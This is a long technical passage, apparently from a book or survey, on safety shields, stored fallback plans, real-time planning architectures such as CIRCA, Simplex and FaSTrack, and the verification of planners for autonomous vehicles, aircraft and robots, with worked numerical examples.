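A shield is a program that blocks unsafe actions before an agent can choose them. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) computes one in advance by dividing the states into cells and working out which actions are safe in each. For many systems that combine continuous motion with discrete events, no algorithm can always decide which states are reachable. The tool therefore tests a finite number of states in each cell, so its shields are approximate.

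An on-line shield covers only the agent's immediate future. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) considers agents that make occasional decisions, such as a robot that chooses a corridor at each junction. While the robot drives along one corridor, the shield builds a small model of everything that could happen soon after the next junction. It calculates how likely each choice is to lead to harm within a fixed number of steps, and blocks those that are too risky. It must finish before the robot reaches the junction.

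When other agents move at random, a finite horizon saves time and also helps the agent compare choices by their probability of harm. Over an unlimited period, that probability is often 1 whatever the agent does. With a risk of 0.1% per step, for example, the probability of harm is about 1% over ten steps and 99.995% over 10,000.

In a critical situation, the shield in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) can restrict the agent to the least risky actions. Like the ACAS X table, it still gives useful guidance when no action is completely safe. But it has no equivalent of the safe set at the end of a plan, so an action with a low risk over ten steps may lead to a state where every choice is dangerous on the eleventh.

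### Model checking on a small robot

Chandler, Porr and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning*, put a model checker on a wheeled robot with a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer. Model checkers normally look for a run of a system that violates a required property. Chandler and colleagues instead give theirs the property that the robot can never pass through safe states to one where the way ahead is clear. They hope this property is false, because any run that violates it is a plan for reaching such a state safely.

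The model has only 15 states. When the robot detects an obstacle ahead, the program uses the latest laser scan to mark which states are safe, then searches for a plan of two, three or four steps. One two-step plan, for example, is to turn left and drive on. If walls are close on both sides, the robot turns twice and goes back the way it came.

Planning took at most 21.61 milliseconds, against a deadline of 100 milliseconds. The search itself used less than 3 kilobytes of memory. An earlier system built on SPIN, a general-purpose model checker, needed about three seconds, mostly to compile the model and pass messages; checking the model took only about 20 milliseconds. Chandler and colleagues avoid that delay by keeping the same small graph and changing only its labels.

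They compared the planner with a robot that reacted to one obstacle at a time. Each robot made 45 runs from a dead end. The reactive robot had three collisions and the planning robot had none. If both were equally likely to collide, the reactive robot would have all three collisions about 12% of the time, so this result is weak evidence by itself. Each robot also made two five-minute runs around a larger area. The reactive robot had six collisions and spent 168 seconds in a dead end, while the planning robot had no collisions and spent 12 seconds getting away from the entrance.

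"Clear" here means only that the laser scan showed no obstacle within a set distance, so a plan's last state is not proven to lie in a safe set. The robot also relies on a simpler rule that makes it stop if something comes too close and it has no plan. Chandler and colleagues give an informal proof that no obstacle enters the zone around the robot while it drives straight. The proof assumes that nothing else moves and that sideways errors are negligible, although their robot veered strongly to the right in early tests. They also acknowledge that the robot has no destination and could go round in circles.

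### Hidden and hostile road users

A car cannot check road it cannot see, but it can treat the edge of its view as an obstacle and drive slowly enough to stop before reaching it. With 30 metres of visible road before a blind bend, the car from the first example could drive at up to 15 metres per second. If another car might come round the bend on the same narrow lane at the same speed, each must be able to stop within 15 metres, and the limit falls to 10 metres per second. If a pedestrian might step out from behind a van 5 metres ahead, the limit is 5 metres per second, or 18 km/h.

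*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) applies this reasoning to a planner that keeps its last verified fail-safe manoeuvre. The designer has to choose how gently the car brakes in that manoeuvre. Braking at 2.5 metres per second squared instead of 5 is more comfortable, but the car then needs 90 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. It will find that much free road less often, and so will have to use the manoeuvre more.

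A hostile driver is a harder case. The worst-case methods already treat other road users as opponents, but they assume those opponents stay within the model's limits. If the planner drops an assumption only after someone breaks it, it may be too late to avoid a collision. For example, if two cars approach each other at 20 metres per second each and one crosses the centre line when they are 30 metres apart, 0.75 seconds remain before they meet. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* concludes that guaranteeing safety forever is not possible in general when obstacles move, and achieves it only in two special cases.

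### The cost of caution

An agent that allows for everything others might do may hardly move. Althoff, Althoff and colleagues point out in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* that the set of inevitable collision states in a crowd is often so large that a robot has to stop and wait too much. The fallback manoeuvres can also be unpleasant. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) describes some of the proper responses as "quite harsh" on comfort and fuel use.

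Pek and colleagues reply that a rejected plan often becomes acceptable a moment later, when new measurements rule out some of what other road users could have done. Meanwhile, the car follows the first part of its intended route, and it usually finds a new fail-safe trajectory before it has to use the old one. Matthias Althoff of the Technical University of Munich (TUM) says in the university's announcement *Security software for autonomous vehicles* that the safety layer caused no loss of driving performance in simulations. This is the developers' own assessment, and it depends on the assumption that other road users mostly obey traffic rules. Without that assumption, the areas they could reach would be larger and the car would have to stop more often.

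Some designers accept a weaker guarantee called passive safety, under which the robot may be involved in a collision but will be standing still when it happens. This protects people who can avoid a stationary robot, but it would do little to protect passengers whose car has stopped in the fast lane of a motorway.

Althoff, Althoff and colleagues instead estimate the probability of a collision from each state and let the robot continue if that probability is low enough. They also take into account that people may move out of the robot's way. This lets the robot get through crowds more easily, but its designer has to set the limit according to how many decisions the robot makes. A robot that decides ten times a second and accepts a new one-in-a-million risk each time would have a collision about every 28 hours on average.

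## Combining stored reactions with on-line planning

Pek and colleagues' safety layer stores one fail-safe trajectory at a time and leaves everything else to the planner. Other architectures use stored reactions for all urgent decisions, so the planner can take as long as it needs for the rest.

### CIRCA, a planner without a deadline

Musliner, Durfee and Shin (1995), in *World modeling for the dynamic construction of real-time control plans*, distinguish two ways of using AI under hard deadlines. A system can try to be "intelligent in real-time", which requires the planner itself to meet the deadlines, or "intelligent about real-time", where the planner works out which reactions the agent needs and how often it must run them, and a separate program runs them. Their Cooperative Intelligent Real-time Control Architecture (CIRCA) takes the second approach.

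CIRCA's planner produces test-action pairs, each consisting of a test and the action to take if the test succeeds. A scheduler arranges the pairs in a repeating loop. An executor then runs only this loop, on its own processor.

In the main example, a simulated robot arm packs parts from a conveyor belt into a box. If a part is still at the end of the belt when the next one arrives, it falls off, which counts as a failure because the parts may be fragile or explosive. An emergency light can also come on at any time, and the arm then has 30 seconds to push a button. The environment model contains a failure state and three kinds of transition:

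| Transition | Example | When it can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Event | the emergency light comes on | at any moment |
| Temporal | the 30 seconds run out | only after a minimum delay |
| Action | the arm pushes the button | within a time the schedule guarantees |

No controller can react before an event, so the planner must avoid every state from which an event leads straight to failure. The planner can prevent a temporal transition by making sure an action always happens before it.

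Suppose a test-action pair takes at most *C* seconds and the executor runs it at least once every *P* seconds. In the worst case, the light comes on just after the test reads the sensors, so the executor detects it only on the next run and completes the action up to *P* + *C* seconds after the light came on. The action prevents the failure if *P* + *C* is less than the minimum delay. For example, the pair that places a rectangular part in the box takes up to 2.7 seconds and must run at least once every 11.2 seconds, so the part is in the box at most 13.9 seconds after the arm grips it.

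If the arm is carrying a part when the light comes on, it has to halt, put the part on the table and then push the button. The values of *P* + *C* for these three actions must add up to less than 30 seconds. The planner gives longer actions longer periods, but the executor cannot interrupt an action, so every period must also be longer than the longest action. Musliner and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks that take 10 and 100 milliseconds and share a limit of 500. Dividing the spare 390 milliseconds in proportion to the tasks' lengths would give the short task a period of 35 milliseconds, which the executor could not meet while the long task was running. CIRCA first allots 100 milliseconds to each period and then divides the rest in proportion, which gives periods of 117 and 272 milliseconds. The executor can meet both by alternating the tasks.

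The planner starts from the initial states, adds the states that events and delays could lead to, and picks an action for each. It backtracks if it cannot prevent a failure or if the scheduler cannot fit all the pairs into a loop. One version of the packing problem has more than 5,100 states, but the planner examined only 330 of them, and the finished plan confines the robot to 158.

CIRCA also shortens the tests. The first plan pushes the button in four states, each described by 11 features. CIRCA can recognise these states by testing only whether the light is on and the gripper is free, because no other state that can occur in the model passes both tests. The shorter tests make the loop faster, but if the model is missing a state, the arm may push the button when it should not.

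The planner needs no deadline because every plan has to keep the agent safe indefinitely. If a part with an unfamiliar shape arrives, the robot stacks it on the table while the planner works out how to pack it. If the table fills up, the robot stops the conveyor, so a slow planner delays the packing but cannot cause a failure. The executor switches to the new plan only in a state that both plans cover.

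The guarantee assumes that actions always succeed, that the sensors can identify the states that matter, and that the agent has some safe way to wait. If the scheduler cannot fit in every reaction, CIRCA can run the less important ones without a guarantee, in time the guaranteed ones do not use.

### Choosing a response by the time to failure

An aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait for a plan. In 1997, Atkins, Durfee and Shin, in *Buying Time for Resource-Bounded Planning*, proposed giving CIRCA a cache of plans built before the flight. When the aircraft enters a state that its current plan does not cover, the system works out the shortest time in which that state could lead to failure, and responds accordingly:

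- If failure could come before any planner finishes, the executor retrieves a stored contingency plan.
- If there is somewhat more time, the system uses a faster planning method, such as adapting the plan from a similar case.
- If failure is a long way off or impossible, it runs the full planner.

Contingency plans are small because they only have to avoid failure, and the system builds them only for the coming flight. *Avoiding Failure via Pre-planned Responses and Time-Bounded Planning* (Atkins and Durfee, 1997) describes a version with two stores: a small cache inside the executor for the most urgent cases, and a larger store for cases that leave time to download a plan.

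Atkins, Durfee and Shin give the example of an aircraft that detects a landing-gear failure on final approach. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it is 60 seconds from touchdown, needs 15 seconds to start climbing, and has a planner that can take two minutes. If it plans from scratch, the planner has only 45 seconds, so the aircraft may land without its wheels. If it instead retrieves a stored go-around plan in a tenth of a second, it can climb away and fly a five-minute circuit of the airport. The planner then has more than four minutes to choose among moving the gear lever up and down, extending the gear by backup means, and dumping fuel for a landing without wheels.

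Atkins and Durfee (1997), in *Detecting and Reacting to Unplanned-for World States*, had tested the same emergency in a flight simulator without the cache. The aircraft crashed in both runs in which the system did not look for the problem. It landed safely in all three runs in which the system detected the problem and had a command to lower the gear. In the remaining two runs, the system detected the problem but had no such command. The aircraft landed in one of them because the gear happened to lock by itself, and in the other it circled until it ran out of fuel. These runs show that detecting the problem helps, but they do not test whether the system can respond in time. Atkins and Durfee assumed that the aircraft was high enough for the planner to finish, and they describe the reaction as only "coincidentally real-time".

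*Planning and Resource Allocation for Hard Real-time, Fault-Tolerant Plan Execution* (Atkins, Abdelzaher and colleagues, 1999) uses a plan cache to handle computer faults. In its example, an aircraft's normal tasks use 92% of the combined capacity of two processors. The same tasks would need 183% of one processor's capacity, so the planner prepares a less demanding plan in advance. If a processor fails, the aircraft declares an emergency and follows directions from air traffic control instead of looking for obstacles itself. The cache holds at most one entry for each listed fault, so designers can bound the time needed to find and start the new plan and include that time in the schedule.

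Atkins, Durfee and Shin expected combining stored and new plans to improve average performance. But they warned that the worst case might be no better than with either method alone, and could be worse because the system spends time choosing how to respond. Suppose almost every unexpected state could lead to failure within two seconds. The cache would then need a plan for nearly all of them, much like a universal plan, and if choosing took 0.2 seconds, the aircraft would have only 1.8 seconds left to react. The method also bases its time limits only on failure, so the agent may stay safe but plan for so long that it can no longer reach its goal.

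### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

NASA tested a related division of labour on Deep Space 1, a spacecraft it launched in October 1998. *Robust Periodic Planning and Execution for Autonomous Spacecraft* (Pell, Gat and colleagues, 1997) describes the pre-flight design of the spacecraft's Remote Agent. The planner had to share a processor with the executive (the program that carries out the plan), the control loops and the fault-recovery software. It was therefore meant to run rarely, typically planning about two weeks at a time.

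Every plan includes the task of making the next one. When the executive reaches that task, it sends the planner the current plan and a record of its decisions so far, then continues with the remaining activities. The planner extends the plan by two weeks.

The planner uses a simplified model because a fully detailed one would make the search too slow. It also gives each activity a range of start and end times, so the executive can handle small problems without a new plan. For example, if the engine may start up to 30 minutes late and each attempt takes ten minutes, the executive can try three times.

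If the plan fails completely, the executive puts the spacecraft into a stable standby mode and calls the planner. Pell and colleagues acknowledge that during a comet encounter, the comet would be out of sight before the planner finished, and the spacecraft would lose all the observations.

The flight test in May 1999 lasted days rather than the years planned in the 1997 design. Within a day, operators noticed that the Remote Agent had not switched off the ion engine as planned. The executive had stalled because of a coordination error between its concurrent threads, which made one thread miss a signal that arrived at the wrong moment and wait indefinitely. The operators ended the run, and a shorter one later that week met the remaining test objectives.

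The planner did not cause this failure. Separating the planner from the executor protects an agent against slow planning, but the executor then has to be reliable. The designers had already dealt with another kind of deadlock on paper, in which a waiting period could not end until a turn was ready to start, and the turn could not start until the waiting period ended. CIRCA's executor runs one action at a time in a fixed loop, so it has no concurrent threads to block each other, but such a loop could not manage a spacecraft's many overlapping activities.

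### Simplex

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s. A complex controller normally operates the machine, while a simple, verified controller stands by. A decision module monitors the machine and switches to the simple controller before the machine leaves the region from which that controller can recover.

How early it must switch depends on how often it checks. Suppose a balancing robot's lean *x* changes at the rate *x* + *u*, where the motor command *u* lies between −1 and 1. Once the lean exceeds 1, the motor cannot bring the robot back. If the complex controller pushes the wrong way for *T* seconds before the simple one takes over, the lean grows from *x* to *x*eᵀ + eᵀ − 1. To keep this below 1, the decision module must switch before the lean reaches

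2e⁻ᵀ − 1.

| Time between checks, including delays | Lean at which to switch |
|---|---|
| 0.01 seconds | 0.98 |
| 0.1 seconds | 0.81 |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.21 |
| 0.7 seconds | no safe value |

With checks every half-second, the complex controller can use only about a fifth of the range from which the robot could recover. If the checks are 0.7 seconds apart, even an upright robot might fall before the simple controller takes over.

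The complex controller can be an on-line planner or newly installed software, because the designer does not have to prove anything about its choices. But the designer must prove that the simple controller, the decision module and the switch between controllers all work, even if the complex controller crashes or uses too much processor time. Sha cited the Boeing 777 as an example of this principle. Its normal flight controller was new and sophisticated, and its secondary controller used control laws based on those of the older 747.

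### FaSTrack

A planner can run faster if it uses a simplified model of the vehicle, but the real vehicle cannot follow the resulting plan exactly. *FaSTrack* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2021) calculates beforehand how far the real vehicle can stray from the plan. It treats the problem as a game in which the real vehicle chases the simplified one. The simplified vehicle tries to get away, and wind and other disturbances hinder the pursuit as much as possible. The solution gives a bound on the tracking error and a stored controller that keeps the real vehicle within that bound.

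Suppose the simplified vehicle moves along a line at up to 1 metre per second and can reverse instantly. The real one can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, but wind can reduce that by 0.4. If the plan reverses while both are moving at full speed, the real vehicle has to change its velocity by 2 metres per second at 1.6 metres per second squared, and the distance between them shifts by 2²/(2 × 1.6) = 1.25 metres. A vehicle that had followed the plan exactly would end up 1.25 metres away from it, while one that had stayed 0.625 metres behind would end up 0.625 metres away on the other side, so the best bound on the distance between them is 0.625 metres. Halving the planned speed would reduce the bound to about 0.16 metres. The vehicle could then use narrower gaps but would travel more slowly.

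While the vehicle is moving, the program repeats these steps:

1. Detect obstacles and enlarge them by the tracking-error bound.
2. Use the simplified model to plan the next state.
3. Compare the real vehicle's state with the planned one.
4. If the error is close to the bound, use the stored controller. Otherwise, use any controller, such as one that saves fuel.

The stored tables depend only on the difference between the two vehicles' states, so they work on any map and are much smaller. *FaSTrack* simulates a car with five state variables and a planner that uses three. At 40 values per variable, a table that stored both states separately would need eight variables and about 6.6 trillion grid points, while a table of the difference needs five variables and about 102 million points.

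For that car, the bound was about 0.065 in the simulation's units of distance, which the planned car covers in about two-thirds of a second. The calculation allowed for disturbances that shift the real car's position at up to a fifth of the planned speed in each direction. If the real vehicle can't keep up with the simplified one, the bound grows over time and guarantees safety only for a limited period.

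The tracking-error bound does not limit how long the planner takes. In the one-dimensional example, the simplified vehicle can stop instantly, so if the planner is late, it can stay where it is while the real vehicle remains within 0.625 metres of it. A vehicle whose simplified model has to keep moving needs another way to stay safe until the planner finishes. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, the obstacles stayed still and the vehicle could detect them far enough ahead to plan round them.

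### gatekeeper and needless takeovers

Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, compare several programs that let an agent follow its planner only while a backup manoeuvre remains available. One of them, called gatekeeper, works as follows:

1. It takes the planner's latest plan and constructs candidates that follow it for some time and then switch to the backup.
2. It simulates the candidates, starting with the one that switches latest.
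3. It accepts the first candidate that stays out of harm throughout and ends in a safe set.
4. The agent follows the plan until the accepted switching time, unless a later check replaces that time. If only an immediate switch passes, or no candidate does, the agent starts the backup.

The proof that a backup stays available is the same induction that applies to fail-safe trajectories.

An earlier method, model predictive shielding, checks only one candidate, which follows the plan for a single step and then switches to the stored reaction. As a result, the reaction can take over unnecessarily. Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second needs 10 metres to stop and is 10.5 metres from a railway crossing. The crossing is 10 metres wide, and no train is due for ten seconds. If the car drives on for a tenth of a second and then brakes, it will stop with its front on the tracks. Model predictive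 shielding therefore makes it brake immediately, even though it could cross before the train arrives.

The gatekeeper program also considers later switching times. If the car is 4 metres long and the road beyond the crossing is clear, it can drive on for 1.5 seconds, brake, and stop just past the crossing. With a three-second horizon and steps of a tenth of a second, gatekeeper may have to simulate 31 candidates instead of one, although it can simulate them in parallel. With a one-second horizon, gatekeeper would also make the car brake.

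Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the planner in control in every state where model predictive shielding does. Their simulations of a moving point and of two scenes with moving obstacles support the theorem. They conclude that many needless takeovers happen because such programs test whether the backup is safe rather than whether the original plan is. A third method, the backup control barrier function, makes smaller corrections by calculating the permitted command closest to the planner's instead of switching to the backup. It can still change a command that would have been safe.

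### Late detection and unsafe fallbacks

An agent can use a stored reaction only if it detects that it needs one. Atkins and Durfee point out that a system with limited resources does not detect an unexpected state unless it has a task that checks for that state. Their version of CIRCA adds tests for three kinds of state: those from which the current plan cannot reach the goal, those that the planner left out because they were unlikely, and those that could lead directly to failure. It cannot detect a problem that involves features missing from its model.

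A reading can also be out of date by the time the agent acts. Musliner and colleagues describe a system that demolishes a building after checking sensors on the doors. Someone could walk in between the check and the explosion. A wide enough ring of sensors around the building can prevent this. If the system takes two seconds to check and fire, and people can run at 8 metres per second, the ring must be at least 16 metres from the building.

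Even if the agent switches in time, the fallback may not be safe in the state the agent has reached. In one of the simulated gear failures, the aircraft kept flying straight ahead to avoid landing without wheels, and crashed when it ran out of fuel. Level flight was classed as safe in the model regardless of how much fuel remained.

Two extensions of gatekeeper allow for changing conditions. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) lets the safe set change over time and requires the backup controller to keep the agent inside it from then on. *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2025) computes the backup before considering any other plan and surrounds it with a safety region like those in a funnel library.

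Neither approach helps if the fallback depends on equipment that has failed. The aircraft that loses a processor needs its radio to receive directions from air traffic control. If the radio fails too, the aircraft needs a different stored plan. Ten components that can fail give ten single failures, 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so a cache that covers combinations soon has the same growth problem as a universal plan.

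## Verifying the plan, the planner or each new plan

However designers combine stored and on-line planning, they need evidence that the agent will act only on safe plans. They can seek it by verifying the stored plans, verifying the planner, or checking each new plan.

| | Stored plan | Planner | Each new plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the designer checks | everything the stored plan could make the agent do | the algorithm, for all inputs | one plan, from the current state |
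| When | before the agent runs | before the agent runs | before the agent executes the plan |
| Main cost | hours of computing, and memory | expert work on the proof and the code | time in every planning cycle |
| What remains unproved | that the environment model is right | that the model, the code and the timing fit the proof | that the model is right, and that some plan will pass |

### Model checking a plan library

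A program can check a table like the one in ACAS X entry by entry. The plans of a belief-desire-intention agent are harder to check because they contain variables and sub-goals, and what the agent does depends on what it already believes. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues use a model checker called Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) for such agents. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) describes how it works:

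1. The designer lists the beliefs that the agent's sensors can produce and the messages it can receive.
2. Each time the agent acts, a test environment can supply any combination of them.
3. AJPF saves the state of the agent's program, follows one combination, then returns and follows the others.
4. It reports any run that violates the required property.

Sensor readings first have to be reduced to a small number of beliefs. For the car with the four-plan library, the distance to the van could be recorded as "at least 60 metres", "25 to 60" or "under 25". The model checker would then find the gap in the library below 25 metres. But the number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no belief, so 20 such beliefs give about a million combinations after every action.

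Dennis and colleagues applied AJPF to a satellite that moves to a position in a formation. Its thrusters have spare fuel lines, and the agent can switch lines if one breaks.

| Faults in the test environment | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| none | 33 | 10 seconds |
| one particular thruster can fail | 2,890 | 7 minutes |
| any of three thrusters can fail | 16,609 | 1 hour 19 minutes |

The last row is for a weaker property, that the satellite either reaches its position or believes that a thruster is broken. Proving that it reaches its position despite repairable faults in all three thrusters would have taken too long.

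The team had already tested this agent in simulation, using a program that inserted faults, and on physical models that they pushed off course by hand. The model checker still found missing plans. For instance, the agent had no plan for handling a report of a newly broken thruster after it had abandoned the manoeuvre.

The proofs depend on stated assumptions, such as that the satellite reaches its position whenever it executes a movement plan. They also concern what the agent believes, so the designer needs separate evidence that the sensors are right to conclude that the satellite really is in position. In a simpler example, a search robot is certain to find a trapped person only if its sensors and motors work and the person does not move.

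### Twelve hours for one vehicle

*Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) checks an agent that controls a vehicle in a close convoy behind a lead vehicle. To join in the middle, a vehicle asks the leader, waits while another vehicle opens a gap of about 17 metres, and changes lane once the leader agrees. The joining vehicle must not start changing lane until it believes the leader has agreed. Checking the agent took AJPF about 12 hours.

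This check uses the program that will control the real vehicle. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out that the check happens off line and so does not slow the agent down. But AJPF has no clocks, and it is too slow to check several vehicles together. Kamali and colleagues therefore used Uppaal, a model checker for timed automata, on a simplified model of a leader and three followers. Each property took less than three seconds to check. They found that a vehicle that completes the joining procedure takes between 50 and 90 seconds to do so.

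They proved that the two sets of results together cover the whole convoy, provided no requirement sets a time limit on a belief. When checking the agent, they replaced an environment that answers within, say, three seconds with one that may answer at any time. The second environment allows everything the first does, so any requirement that holds in the second also holds in the first. They built the Uppaal model by hand, then used AJPF to check that the agent's code behaves the same way.

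The verified agent lacks two procedures that a convoy would need in an emergency. One keeps the vehicles safe during a temporary communication delay, and the other breaks up the convoy if communication does not recover. Adding them made the agent so complex that AJPF could not verify any property. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) later extended the method to the space each vehicle occupies and the space it plans to move into.

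### Restricting how the agent chooses

A designer can also simplify the agent so that there are fewer behaviours to check. Jason, a version of AgentSpeak, handles one event per cycle, so an agent with five events waiting could handle them in 120 different orders.

Izzo, Qu and Veres (2016), in *Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability*, propose LISA, an agent that handles all current events at once and runs every plan whose trigger and context match. It therefore needs no function to select an event or an intention. Its next set of beliefs then depends only on its current beliefs and on chance, such as whether an action succeeds. They outline a proof that such an agent is a Markov chain, a model in which each state leads to others with fixed probabilities. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, can then calculate how likely the agent is to complete its mission.

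One of their examples is a boat that surveys two areas. Suppose each area has five blocks and the boat carries 15 units of fuel. Surveying a block takes one unit in good weather and two in bad. The boat needs one unit to reach the first area, one to move to the second and one to return. If it finishes one area before starting the other, it uses 13 units in good weather, which leaves enough fuel for bad weather in up to two blocks. With a 10% chance of bad weather in each block, it completes the survey about 93% of the time.

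Izzo and colleagues also want the agent to make such calculations during the mission, when several plans suit the same event. They report no running times, so their work does not show whether PRISM could finish before a hard deadline. Plans that run in parallel can issue competing commands. The proposed implementation uses a separate optimiser to weigh these commands, and a designer would have to verify the optimiser too.

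### What a sound planner leaves open

A planning algorithm is sound if every plan it returns is valid in the environment model, whatever the initial state and goal. A single soundness proof covers all future plans, but it does not show that the model is accurate, that the program implements the algorithm correctly, or how long the program takes to run.

The planner's model can be wrong. If a designer forgets that the delivery cart can slip on the ramp, a sound planner will return a route over the ramp. The proof is still correct, because the plan is safe in the model the planner received.

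The program may also differ from the algorithm. For example, some search programs save memory by storing a 32-bit fingerprint of each visited state instead of the state itself. Among 100,000 states, there is about a 69% chance that at least two share a fingerprint. The program may then skip a dangerous state because it has already visited a harmless one with the same fingerprint. A proof that assumes the program can distinguish all states does not rule out this error.

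A sound planner can still miss its deadline, so the designer needs a separate timing certificate. The designer must also show that the planner is useful, because a program that never returns a plan is sound too.

### Checking a plan after the planner has produced it

An independent validator tests a finished plan without relying on the planner's program. VAL, a validator from the international planning competitions, is a well-known example. For a model in which only the agent acts, a validator works as follows:

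1. Start with the current state.
2. Check that the first action is possible, and work out the state it leads to.
3. Check that this state is harmless.
4. Repeat for the remaining actions, then check that the last state meets the goal or lies in a safe set.

For a plan of 200 actions with ten conditions each, a validator needs about 2,000 look-ups to confirm that the actions are possible. If five actions were available at every step, the planner had to find that plan among about 6 × 10¹³⁹ sequences. The validator's code is also much shorter than the planner's, so engineers can examine it more thoroughly.

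A validator can report what is wrong with a plan as well as reject it. *VeriPlan* (2025) translates a plan into a model checker's input language, tests each state against the user's rules, and returns the broken rules so that the planner can try again, though a machine with a deadline may not have time for a second attempt.

If the planner and the validator use the same environment model, an error in that model can go undetected. *Tycho* (2026) describes a game-playing program that writes its own model of each game and replays its plans in that model. The replay shows that a plan is consistent with the model, but the real game may behave differently, so the program observes the result of its actions and plans again. Designers can reduce the risk of shared errors by having a separate team write the validator's model from the original requirements.

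### When checking stops being quick

Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, which is the idea behind the class NP. In the tick-box problem from the theorem on universal plans, a validator can check a proposed sequence by reading it once, but no known method always finds one quickly. However, some planning problems have only exponentially long solutions, which take a validator exponential time just to read.

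Uncertainty can remove the advantage even for a one-step plan. Suppose the agent does not know which of 50 facts about a machine are true, and the machine jams if these facts satisfy a particular 3SAT formula. A validator can quickly check what happens when the agent starts the machine in one known state. To show that starting it is safe in all 2⁵⁰ possible states, the validator must show that no assignment satisfies the formula, and no known method does this quickly for every formula.

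Finding a plan is then a problem at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, so checking a plan is still easier than finding one but may take too long to meet a deadline.

Designers often keep the check quick by overestimating what could happen, as Pek and colleagues do with the areas that other road users could reach. The check may then reject a safe plan.

### Plans that work however the machine behaves

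Sometimes the uncertainty comes from the agent's own hardware. Mission planners usually work with a simple model that leaves out details such as a component's temperature, so a plan can be valid in that model and still fail on the machine. Panjkovic, Cimatti and colleagues (2025), in *Platform-Aware Mission Planning*, therefore combine the planner's model with a timed automaton that describes the platform, meaning the hardware and low-level software that carry out the plan. An acceptable plan has to meet three conditions:

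- It reaches the goal in the planner's model.
- The platform can perform every action at its scheduled time, whatever it has done internally up to then.
- The platform cannot reach a bad state before the plan ends.

In one example, a factory process must include two jobs of 20 time units each and finish within 50. The first job heats a component, which then needs either ten units of rest or a cooling action that takes two. The planner's model includes neither the heat nor the deadline. If the second job starts one unit after the first ends, the component is still too hot. With ten units of rest between the jobs, all 50 units are used up and the process finishes late. With the cooling action, the jobs can run from 1 to 21 and from 25 to 45, which leaves time to finish the process.

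Panjkovic and colleagues compare two ways of finding such plans. The first is to write the problem as one logical formula, which is true if there is a plan that works for every behaviour of the platform, and give it to a general-purpose solver. If no plan of a given length works, the program tries a longer one.

The second method alternates between a planner and a checker. The planner proposes an order of events but leaves their times open. The checker looks for times that work for every behaviour of the platform. If there are none, it finds the shortest opening sequence of events that fails whatever their times, and the planner avoids every plan that starts that way. If the checker rejected only one timetable, the planner could move an action by a fraction of a second and run into the same fault.

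The experiments used versions of the factory problem and a problem in which a rover has to send messages from several places without letting its radio go into standby. Each run had up to four hours and 20 gigabytes of memory. The programs checked only a limited number of platform steps for each start or end of an action in the plan:

| Platform steps checked per plan event | Solved with one formula | Solved with planner and checker |
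|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49 | 63 |
| 3 | 22 | 33 |
| 4 | 8 | 21 |
| 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Total | 87 | 130 |

The second method did better overall because a specialised planner finds candidates quickly, and it needed at most eight rounds. But both methods solved far fewer problems as the limit on platform steps rose, and neither solved any of the factory problems when the limit was five steps per event.

The limit also weakens the guarantee. For a plan with six events and a limit of three steps per event, the program examines 18 platform steps and would miss a fault at the nineteenth. Panjkovic and colleagues argue that designers can work out a sufficient limit for most practical machines, because a machine can take only a limited number of steps in a given time. The soundness proof for the second method also assumes that the planner it calls is sound. The method can take up to four hours to run, so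 it suits missions that engineers plan in advance, or agents that can wait safely, but it is too slow for a car that has to brake.

### Small changes and repeatable tests

A planner can pass all these checks and still be hard to predict. Suppose a car has to pass a branch in the middle of a wide road, and the planner chooses the side that needs the smaller swerve. The car passes on the left if it is 3 centimetres left of the centre, and on the right if it is 3 centimetres right of it. An error of 6 centimetres in the position estimate can therefore change which side the planner chooses. If the choice changes in every planning cycle, the car steers left and right in turn and drives almost straight at the branch, although every plan avoids it. A check that keeps a braking manoeuvre available would stop the car in time but would not get it past the branch.

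The designer can make the planner keep its current side unless the other is better by a clear margin, such as 20 centimetres. The car then behaves more steadily, but its choice depends on its previous plan as well as its current state, so testers have to reproduce both.

Stored plans can also change abruptly. The advisory in the ACAS X table may differ between neighbouring grid points, but an engineer can list every place where it does. An on-line planner's choices depend on its model, cost function and search, and designers usually discover where those choices change by running the planner many times.

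If the planner samples at random or stops at a time limit, repeating a test may produce a different plan. If a planner chooses a dangerous plan in one run out of 1,000 from a particular state, testers need about 3,000 runs from that state for a 95% chance of seeing that plan.

Designers can make the planner repeatable by fixing its random seed and stopping it after a set number of branches instead of a set time. They then need a bound on how long those branches take. The planner on the vehicle has to use the same settings as the tested one, or the test results may not apply to it.

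### Explaining a decision after an accident

To find out why an agent with a stored table acted as it did, investigators need only the recorded state and the version of the table it used. A belief-desire-intention agent can also record which event triggered a plan and which beliefs satisfied the plan's context. Kamali, Dennis and colleagues consider these explicit reasons an advantage of such agents. But the record shows only what the agent believed, so investigators still have to find out whether its sensors were wrong.

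Investigators may have to repeat an on-line planner's whole calculation. To do this, they need the sensor inputs, the environment model, the previous plan, the random seed and the point at which the search stopped. If the inputs are one megabyte per cycle and the car plans ten times a second, an hour of driving produces 36 gigabytes. The car can keep just the last few minutes before an accident.

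Even a perfect replay may not explain a decision satisfactorily. It might show that the planner chose to swerve, with a penalty of 9.8, rather than brake, with a penalty of 10.1, but someone still has to justify the weights used to calculate those penalties. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes IEEE P7001, a standard that sets levels of transparency that assessors can measure and test.

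### What the standards ask

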